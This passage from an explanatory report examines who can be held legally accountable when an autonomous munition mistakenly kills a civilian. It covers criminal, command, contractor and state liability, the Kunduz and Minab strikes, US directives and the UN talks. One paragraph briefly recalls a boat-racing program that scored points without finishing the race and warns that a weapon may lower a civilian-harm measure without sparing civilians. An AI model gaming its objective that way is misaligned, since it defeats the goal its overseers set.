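National military law can go further still. In Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), the lawyer Orenstein points to Article 92 of the US military code, which punishes dereliction of duty. Orenstein says a prosecutor need only prove that a legal duty existed and that the accused culpably neglected it (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *minab revisited*, 2026).

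The three standards would treat our commander roughly as follows.

| Before the launch, the commander | ICC, as its judges read the statute in 2009 | Yugoslavia tribunal | Article 92, if she is American |
|---|---|---|---|
| meant to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, though she would face graver charges |
| knew that the munitions were virtually certain to hit civilians | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
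| knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| knew of no serious risk, but only because she hadn't read the test report | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if it was her duty to read it |
| could not have known | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The van driver's death belongs in the last row, where the choice of standard makes no difference. The dispute over recklessness concerns the third row, and it matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles. A soldier who shoots a civilian usually either knew whom he was shooting at or made a mistake. Someone who releases twenty munitions knows of a risk spread over many people, but almost never knows that a particular person will die. If only virtual certainty counts, a commander can release a badly tested weapon near a town without committing a crime that the ICC could prosecute.

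The law of war permits some risk to civilians, however, so a recklessness standard is fair to commanders only if judges separate unreasonable risks from those that war ordinarily involves. They would have to do this using error rates that may come from a test range in another climate.

### Her superiors

Officers can be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor took part in. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish it. The superior must also have known, or had reason to know, of the crime and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report it. The ICC applies a stricter test to military commanders, who can be guilty if they should have known.

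The doctrine of command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A munition resembles a subordinate in that it carries out a mission the commander gives it, but it has no state of mind, so it can't commit a crime, and no officer can punish it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic relied on this argument in their report *Mind the Gap* (2015).

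Treating the commander as the subordinate and her colonel as the superior doesn't help the widow either. If the commander committed no crime, the colonel can't be responsible for one under this doctrine. The colonel may still have committed an offence of his own, for example by hiding a bad test result from the commander.

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller uses the doctrine differently, to define "meaningful human control". He observes that commanders have never controlled every shot their troops fire. The law holds them responsible for how they run an operation, and he thinks the term should mean whatever control they need to do that responsibly. They must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do, limit at least the time and place of its use, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

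His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander might confine it to stretches of road far from towns, send it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she might also need a list of protected buildings or a human supervisor. If the enemy could jam the supervisor's link, she would need to be able to decide beforehand whether the weapon continues or stops when it loses contact.

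Miller also answers an objection from Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond. Crootof argues that a commander isn't criminally liable if she uses a weapon as its designers intended and takes every reasonable precaution, but it still does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller accepts this but denies that it is a loophole. If a satellite-guided bomb unexpectedly malfunctions and hits a house, the pilot has probably not broken the law either. He adds that an error is only unforeseeable the first time. After that, the commander must report it, ensure that someone investigates and take steps to prevent another. If she carries on as before, it will be hard to claim that she had no warning.

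This is a good answer to the worry that commanders could plead surprise forever. But the software may repeat an error many times before anyone learns of it. If an army launches fifty raids on the same afternoon, several ice-cream vans may burn before the first report arrives. Investigators must also decide what counts as the same error. An officer who learns that the software has attacked an ice-cream van may not realise that it will also attack a cement mixer, unless somebody works out that the tube on the van's roof caused the first mistake. Matthew Miller recognises this difficulty, and says that if investigators can't find out why the software did what it did, commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

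Command responsibility punishes superiors who ignore crimes, and the first strike on a van wasn't a crime, so he may be too confident when he writes that a commander who fails to investigate could be criminally liable. A prosecutor would do better to treat the failure to investigate as a breach of military duty, or as evidence that the commander was reckless when she launched again.

### The makers

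A civil claim against the manufacturer does not require proof of the mental element. Under US law, the widow could try to show that the munition differed from its design, that the design itself was defective, or that the company gave too little warning. Every copy of the software recognises launchers by the tube, so her claim would be about the design.

Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The company would say that nobody could have foreseen the problem with the tube. The widow's lawyers would reply that engineers have long known that networks learn such shortcuts, and that a few tests on vans with things on their roofs would have exposed this one. The lawyers might well win that argument if a court ever heard it.

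The widow's suit against the company would probably fail, because US law gives military contractors two strong defences. The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor told the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. Under this test, the company had no duty to report a danger it hadn't discovered. The widow's best reply is that the specifications the government approved may have included a required accuracy, but they didn't include the rule about tubes, which nobody wrote.

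The second defence comes from a law that bars claims against the US government over combat activities in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims, reasoning that in combat the law imposes no duty of reasonable care toward those at whom the military directs force, even by mistake, and that allowing suits against the contractors would undermine that policy. The same reasoning would apply to the van, so the widow would lose regardless of foreseeability, even if the company had been careless.

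People who work for a manufacturer can be held criminally liable only in extreme cases. The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. An engineer could be guilty of a war crime for deliberately making the software hunt civilians, but not for honestly failing to foresee that it might mistake an ice-cream van for a target. The government that buys the weapon has more power over the manufacturer than any victim does, because it can withhold payment, cancel the contract or prosecute the company for faking test results.

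### The state

The state is the easiest defendant to connect with the strike. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), whatever a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own conduct. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, explain that this holds whether a person or a machine performed the act. They write about software that attacks computer networks, but the rule is general. The rule is harder to apply when a state works through a militia it doesn't openly command. In such cases, the International Court of Justice has required proof that the state had effective control of the operation, and has held that paying for and equipping the fighters isn't enough.

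A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, but only if it breached international law, and unforeseeability can affect whether it did. A state whose forces took all feasible precautions has met its duty of precaution even if the wrong person dies. Lawyers disagree about the duty to attack only military targets. Some hold that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, so the state owes the victim's widow nothing. Others hold that an attack on a civilian is a breach whatever the attacker believed, and that the mistake matters only to the guilt of individuals. The state would then owe reparation, although the widow might have no court in which to claim it, because states are generally immune from suit in one another's courts.

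In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposed strict liability for war torts, meaning serious violations of humanitarian law for which the state is responsible. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't need to prove fault. She argued that autonomous weapons may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody has committed a war crime even though the result looks like one. She compared this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured people on a new scale and courts developed modern accident law in response. According to Nayak and colleagues, her case for state responsibility rests on the absence of any individual with the necessary intent.

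Strict liability would largely solve the problem of compensating victims of unforeseeable strikes, because the state would have to pay even if it was not at fault. It would also give the state a reason to look for flaws in a weapon before launch, since it would be liable even for those it did not know about. One objection is that a state would then pay when an autonomous munition makes a mistake but not when a pilot does, so it might send the pilot even if he is more likely to kill civilians. Covering both would remove that incentive, but it would cost states much more and they would be less likely to agree to it.

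States have sometimes paid without admitting fault. In 1996, eight years after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. It described the payment as voluntary and accepted no legal liability. Iran had already brought a case before the International Court of Justice, which the families could not do themselves.

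### Was the launch itself unlawful?

A prosecutor might do better to focus on the commander's decision to launch the weapon than on the strike itself, because she could have known at launch that she couldn't predict the weapon's individual choices.

Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, that use a weapon that can't be directed at one, or that have effects the attackers can't limit as the law requires. The clearest precedent is the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2007 judgment against Milan Martić, a leader of the rebel Serbs in Croatia, who had Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb in May 1995. The rockets carried cluster warheads, and at that range they could land anywhere in an area about a kilometre across. The judges held that the Orkan was an indiscriminate weapon when used in this way against a city, and they convicted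 Martić even though he could not have predicted who would die.

Matthew Miller argues that false positives make a weapon inherently indiscriminate only if they are so frequent that a commander couldn't direct it at a military target under any battlefield conditions. Otherwise, they restrict where she may use it. In good conditions, the munitions are far more accurate than such a weapon. Releasing them could well be lawful while the area holds many launchers and little civilian traffic. It would be very hard to defend after most of the launchers have left and the traffic has returned, if the commander knew or should have known about the change. No treaty states the error rate at which releasing such weapons becomes unlawful.

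Protocol I also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) argues that people can meet this duty while using a machine they can't predict, even one that keeps learning in the field. She finds it far from clear that the duty requires any minimum of human control. She argues that requiring a person to approve every attack might lead to more civilian deaths if the machine can process more information than the person can.

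Under a test by the military lawyer Alan Schuller, people must be able to reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with the law, but they needn't predict each decision. Hua builds on this test but thinks it too lenient, because engineers may one day be able to program a weapon to minimise civilian harm. She argues that the principle of military necessity would then require them to make compliance as predictable as they can, rather than just reasonably predictable.

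This gives supporters of such weapons their best legal argument. Matthew Miller similarly says that an exceptionally reliable weapon could help a commander meet her duty to take precautions, much as precision bombs do now. If the munitions made fewer mistakes than a helicopter crew, a lawyer might have to ask why she had sent the crew. But the argument depends on knowing how the weapon will perform where she plans to use it. A weapon that learns to minimise some measure of civilian harm may also lower the measure without sparing civilians, just as the boat-racing program scored points without finishing the race.

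Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to determine, long before any launch, whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its armed forces review their weapons too. Reviewers of the munitions would examine how often the software misidentifies civilian vehicles, and might approve the munitions only for use in open country or only with a supervisor.

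These reviews help with accountability because they leave a document with an official's name on it. But reviewers consider how a weapon is expected to be used, and an honest review can miss the tube just as the tests did. In 2014, the ICRC reported that it was unclear how anyone could adequately test such weapons, because there were no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. States also rarely publish reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell a careful one from a formality. A review also goes out of date when the software changes. If engineers retrain the network after the strike on the van, the army will be using software that its lawyers haven't examined, unless it treats the update as a new weapon and reviews it.

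### Is there an accountability gap?

In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch concluded that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers would in most cases escape liability for harm done by fully autonomous weapons. It accepted that someone who used such a weapon with criminal intent would be guilty, but was concerned about cases in which nobody meant any harm. It argued that without personal accountability there would be less to deter future crimes, and victims would not have the satisfaction of seeing anyone punished.

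Paola Gaeta, a specialist in international criminal law at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, has doubted that autonomous weapons create a special gap in responsibility. She spoke on "the alleged responsibility gap" at the ICRC's expert meeting in 2016. Criminal law punishes only people who were at fault, so there have always been some deaths for which no one could be convicted, whatever the cause. A state also remains responsible for breaches by its forces when no individual is guilty.

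The routes above largely support her view. Recklessness, neglect of duty and an indiscriminate launch would each allow someone to be held to account when people could have known that a weapon's behaviour was unpredictable. These routes don't cover a strike that nobody had reason to expect, but a satellite-guided bomb can also cause such a strike.

Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument on two points, though. When no person decides on each target, prosecutors lose much of the evidence they rely on, because nobody can testify about why the munition selected the van. And if armies release thousands of such weapons, a kind of case that used to be rare could become routine without any change in the law. Accountability would then depend mostly on the state responsibility Gaeta describes, which victims can seldom enforce. How much accountability would be lost depends on how well the law works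 when people choose the targets.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

US Central Command published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off without a full briefing, and equipment failures kept them from exchanging information with headquarters. When the coordinates led them to an empty field, they looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and Médecins Sans Frontières had sent its coordinates to US forces days earlier.

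Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands and removal from command, but none faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said that the strike wasn't a war crime because it was unintentional. His conclusion follows from the narrow view of the mental element, but critics objected that recklessness could be enough for a war crime. The United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

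People made every decision at Kunduz and no one was tried, so having a human choose the target doesn't guarantee a trial. But investigators could ask the crew what they had seen and why they fired, and use the answers to identify who had failed and how. In the case of the van, investigators could question only people who hadn't chosen it as the target.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

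A Tomahawk fired at chosen coordinates isn't an autonomous weapon, but the strike is relevant here because people selected and approved the target, and some of them may have relied on software.

In March, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation into the strike on the Iranian school (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The Pentagon has published none of its findings, so outsiders know of them only from unnamed officials. Two people briefed on the early findings said Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, 2026). The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval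 compound, but satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance.

Officials involved in the investigation later told the Los Angeles Times about several missed chances. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The demand for an overwhelming attack, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, left little time to check them. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

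AI's role in the strike is unsettled, and none of the following accounts establishes that software chose the school. The same officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven, the targeting software. Their main complaint about Maven was that staff expected it to flag stale information, which it didn't do. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data. In March, Bo (2026) had written in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that the early press reports seemed to point mainly to human error.

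Lawyers also disagree about whether the strike was a crime. Rona (2026) stresses in *The Iranian School Strike* that an attack can violate the law of war without being a war crime. Bo agrees that failing to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the people responsible could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk. According to the legal website Lawfare, individuals may be guilty if they were reckless enough.

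In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the report is not legally binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need.

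The mission could say that "the US" was aware of the risk, but a prosecutor in a criminal court would also have to prove that a particular person was aware of it. The analyst who saw the changes in 2019 didn't choose the target, and the officers who approved it may never have seen the analyst's notes. An organisation can have all the facts it needs to avoid a disaster while no single member knows enough to be guilty. Dereliction of duty may be the more realistic charge, as Orenstein argued, because the prosecutor would only have to show that someone had a duty to check the site and neglected it.

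The most important difference between the Minab strike and the strike on the van is that nobody can plausibly call Minab unforeseeable, since images that anyone could buy showed a football pitch and play markings in the yard. If an unexplained choice by a neural network had been among the causes, investigators would have had to work that out as well. Bo warns that such systems could seriously hamper efforts to find out what went wrong.

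Even without that obstacle, the families have received very little. The United States had announced no compensation by early October, the journalist Jeremy Scahill said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

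## How much human control do states and armed forces require?

No treaty sets a minimum level of human control for autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, but a government that wants a more specific rule has to write one for its own forces. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has set the US rule since 2012 and is among the most detailed any government has published. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are still trying to agree on a common standard.

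### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news article, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the directive was unchanged. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, covered weapons that engage targets without further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 version uses "an operator" instead, which changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

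Under the central rule of the US Department of Defense's directive, the design of a weapon with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department doesn't define "appropriate". In a paper for the CCW in August 2018, the US government called the word flexible because there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every situation. It added that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling it. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and doesn't require a human in the loop.

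Our twenty munitions would count as autonomous under the directive, because the commander names a type of vehicle and not particular vehicles. The Pentagon would have to take them through roughly these steps:

1. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the project: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the design takes account of risks to "non-targets" and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
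2. Testers must establish that the munitions function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". They also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior".
3. The munitions must finish their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from an operator. Without a radio link, they can only stop.
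4. Before the munitions enter service, three officials must approve them again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then the force needs training for operators, a full legal review, and a way to notice changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures.
5. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the munitions fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. If new software differs so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, the officials have to review it again.

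This procedure addresses several of the problems that make a weapon unforeseeable. Monitoring might show that the launchers have left the box and civilian traffic has returned. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit, and an auditor looking through the training pictures might notice that nearly every launcher had a tube on its roof.

It sets no maximum error rate, however. An under secretary oversees work to establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and in the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Somebody in the Pentagon therefore has to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable. But the officials who sign the approvals are identifiable, and an inquiry could ask them for their reasons.

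Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles are exempt from the senior review, though they still go through the ordinary approval process. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a draft measure, would require notice of such waivers.

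### How "appropriate" differs from "meaningful"

The Pentagon directive's central rule requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement over their use, and a separate rule requires the people who use them to do so with "appropriate care". Most accounts of meaningful human control are instead about what people do in each attack. Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase, wanted control over "individual attacks", whereas the Pentagon can treat a single decision to release twenty munitions as the exercise of judgement over everything they hit.

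The munitions could therefore pass the Pentagon's review and still fail the tests proposed by Roff and Moyes or by Amoroso and Tamburrini. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions are much closer to the directive. Like the directive, they require informed decisions, testing and training, but don't require that anyone be able to recall the weapon.

A flexible standard is useful because a ship's gun firing at missiles and a munition searching farmland for trucks need different kinds of supervision. One fixed rule for both would probably either prevent the ship from defending itself or require too little supervision of the munition. But it is hard to prove that someone violated an undefined standard. A military lawyer reviewing the strike on the van could check whether our commander followed the directive's procedure, but the directive does not define what level of judgement is appropriate.

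### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and reported, in an article on NDTV, that a new chapter about the future predicts a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts them and people monitor it. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

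The doctrine does not itself authorise such systems. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output, makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. In response to Bloomberg, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, the official was promising more human control than the directive requires.

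On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and its definitions of two of these words bear directly on unforeseeable decisions.

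*Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this is very demanding, since 300 tests without an error in one kind of terrain don't establish the error rate in another. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It is unclear from this definition whether corrective action means calling off a munition in flight or retraining the software after the munition has killed the van's driver.

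According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum preserves clear lines of accountability. But the memorandum's accountability policy concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and commanders must answer for meeting those obligations. The only provision that covers foreign civilians killed in a mistaken strike is the general requirement that AI systems operate lawfully.

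The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and no new directive had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have a new text it hasn't published. The 2023 version came out with a public announcement, but the April doctrine did not. Members of Congress may know more, because a law passed in December 2023 requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days.

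Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes might endanger American troops. He worried about friendly fire, civilian deaths and enemies exploiting a hastily fielded weapon. If an enemy tricked the weapon into killing people in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether its group for autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

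Gallego worried that a faster process would weaken the tests and reviews that justify confidence in autonomous weapons, but he didn't ask the Pentagon to give the weapons up. The memorandum's supporters can answer that it also orders new testing methods, and that an annual review would keep the rules more up to date with the technology than they were under the 2012 directive, which the Pentagon took ten years to revise.

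The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no AI supplier can disable a system that the forces depend on, or prevent its use. In January, Hegseth had ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, an AI company, refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

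There is a good democratic argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. A commander also can't safely depend on software that its maker might switch off during a war. But if the government alone decides, one group of people who know the software's weaknesses can no longer refuse a use they think it can't handle.

### The Senate committee's rules

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put many of the directive's requirements into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. The text came mainly from Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

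The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it involves. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. If a court took "allow for supervision" to mean supervision throughout the mission, our munitions without a radio link would not meet the requirement. The directive is more permissive because it lets a weapon operate alone if it stops at the limits the commander set.

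Two other provisions would help investigators. One would require systems to record the data and logic they used to select a target. For the van, the record might include the camera image and the match score, though for a neural network the "logic" may be little more than a long list of numbers. The other would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an officer reported the first mistaken strike on a van, other units could find out before their own munitions made the same mistake.

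The bill would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a much clearer limit than any it sets on conventional weapons. It would give important testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut by two-thirds. None of these provisions takes effect unless Congress passes them and the president signs them.

### A command for autonomous warfare

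On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders plan to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but the leaders wrote in a memo of 30 November that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

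The plan doesn't change the rules on human judgement. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A single headquarters might train operators more consistently than separate programmes do. It would also send many more weapons through a review process that relies on a few senior officials, while they are under pressure to move faster.

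### What ten AI projects reveal

On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a study of how closely the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report from KJZZ, gives the main results. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 current projects. Some of these projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or support tactical decisions.

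| What the officials reported | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI | 4 |
| They didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

The tenets come from a 2021 memo that isn't a formal department instruction, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles, from which the tenets evolved, and with its strategy for responsible AI. A weapon project that departs from the tenets may therefore also fail to meet the directive. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three officials didn't know about monitoring.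 The six who had identified risks may also have been doing their jobs well, since finding no risks in a battlefield AI system is arguably more worrying.

Ten projects are far too few to describe the whole programme. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The sample also includes tools that aren't weapons, so it can't establish how common these problems are among autonomous weapons.

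In 2023, the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI. By February 2026 only three were filled, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. These figures don't depend on the survey's sample. The officials in the survey said that better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but hadn't acted on it by 22 October.

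### The UN talks from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, their first general agreement on these weapons. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Another calls for weapons to operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles commit states to very little on the amount of control. Interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages" of a weapon's life, provided that the weapon's use is lawful. None of the principles requires a weapon to be predictable.

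The expert group's later drafts went further, using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", which campaigners and many other states prefer. Under the 2025 draft, people should also be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, an expectation that is not in the guiding principles. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the group reached consensus in September 2026 on elements for a possible instrument but left its legal status open.

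The UN General Assembly had been adding pressure from outside. It decides such matters by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on disarmament aren't binding. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

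The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported such an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

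Much of the argument was about wording. Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, its president told reporters (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of one was "still open", according to Anews.

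Some of the 163 states that voted in favour in New York may not support a treaty, because a government can vote for a non-binding call to negotiate "an instrument" without deciding whether it would accept a binding one. Only 128 states are parties to the CCW, where the size of the majority doesn't matter much because decisions require consensus. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stricter rules, but without the United States and Russia, which joined neither of those treaties.

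### Why the United States and Russia resist binding rules

American diplomats have long argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and that a new treaty might prohibit weapons that would save lives. In 2018 the United States told the CCW that autonomy could make it easier to obey that law. Its examples included munitions that destroy themselves if they find no target, better tools for detecting civilians, and robots that don't have to fire quickly in self-defence. Some of these are modest and plausible, but in 2021 Bode and Huelss, two scholars of international relations, called the general claim speculative, especially for fast-changing places such as cities.

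The other American reason is competition. In its memorandum, the White House accuses the country's rivals of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was riskier than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". If a force's own rules require its drones to stop fighting when their communication links fail, it may lose people and battles to an opponent whose drones keep fighting.

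In principle, a treaty would address that worry by binding both sides. But an inspector may not be able to tell whether a drone waits for human approval before attacking, because an army can change that with new software. So a government that expects to obey the treaty but suspects its rival won't has a reason to refuse, even if it dislikes the weapons. Supporters of a treaty can reply that states already accept rules of war that are hard to verify, including the ban on targeting civilians.

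In papers to the CCW over several years, Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient for these weapons, that states lack an agreed understanding of what they would be regulating, and that a ban could hold back civilian technology. The expert group's agreement on a working definition has weakened the second of these arguments. Russia accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. This is hard to reconcile with any common standard, because a state that sets its own requirement can hardly fail to meet it.

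In 2022 China proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. Which weapons the ban would cover depends heavily on this definition. Our munitions don't learn in flight, so on a strict reading they would fall outside the ban even without a radio link.

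### The Red Cross case for banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. In the position it adopted in 2021, it described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It repeated its call for a treaty after the November conference, which it said had missed an opportunity.

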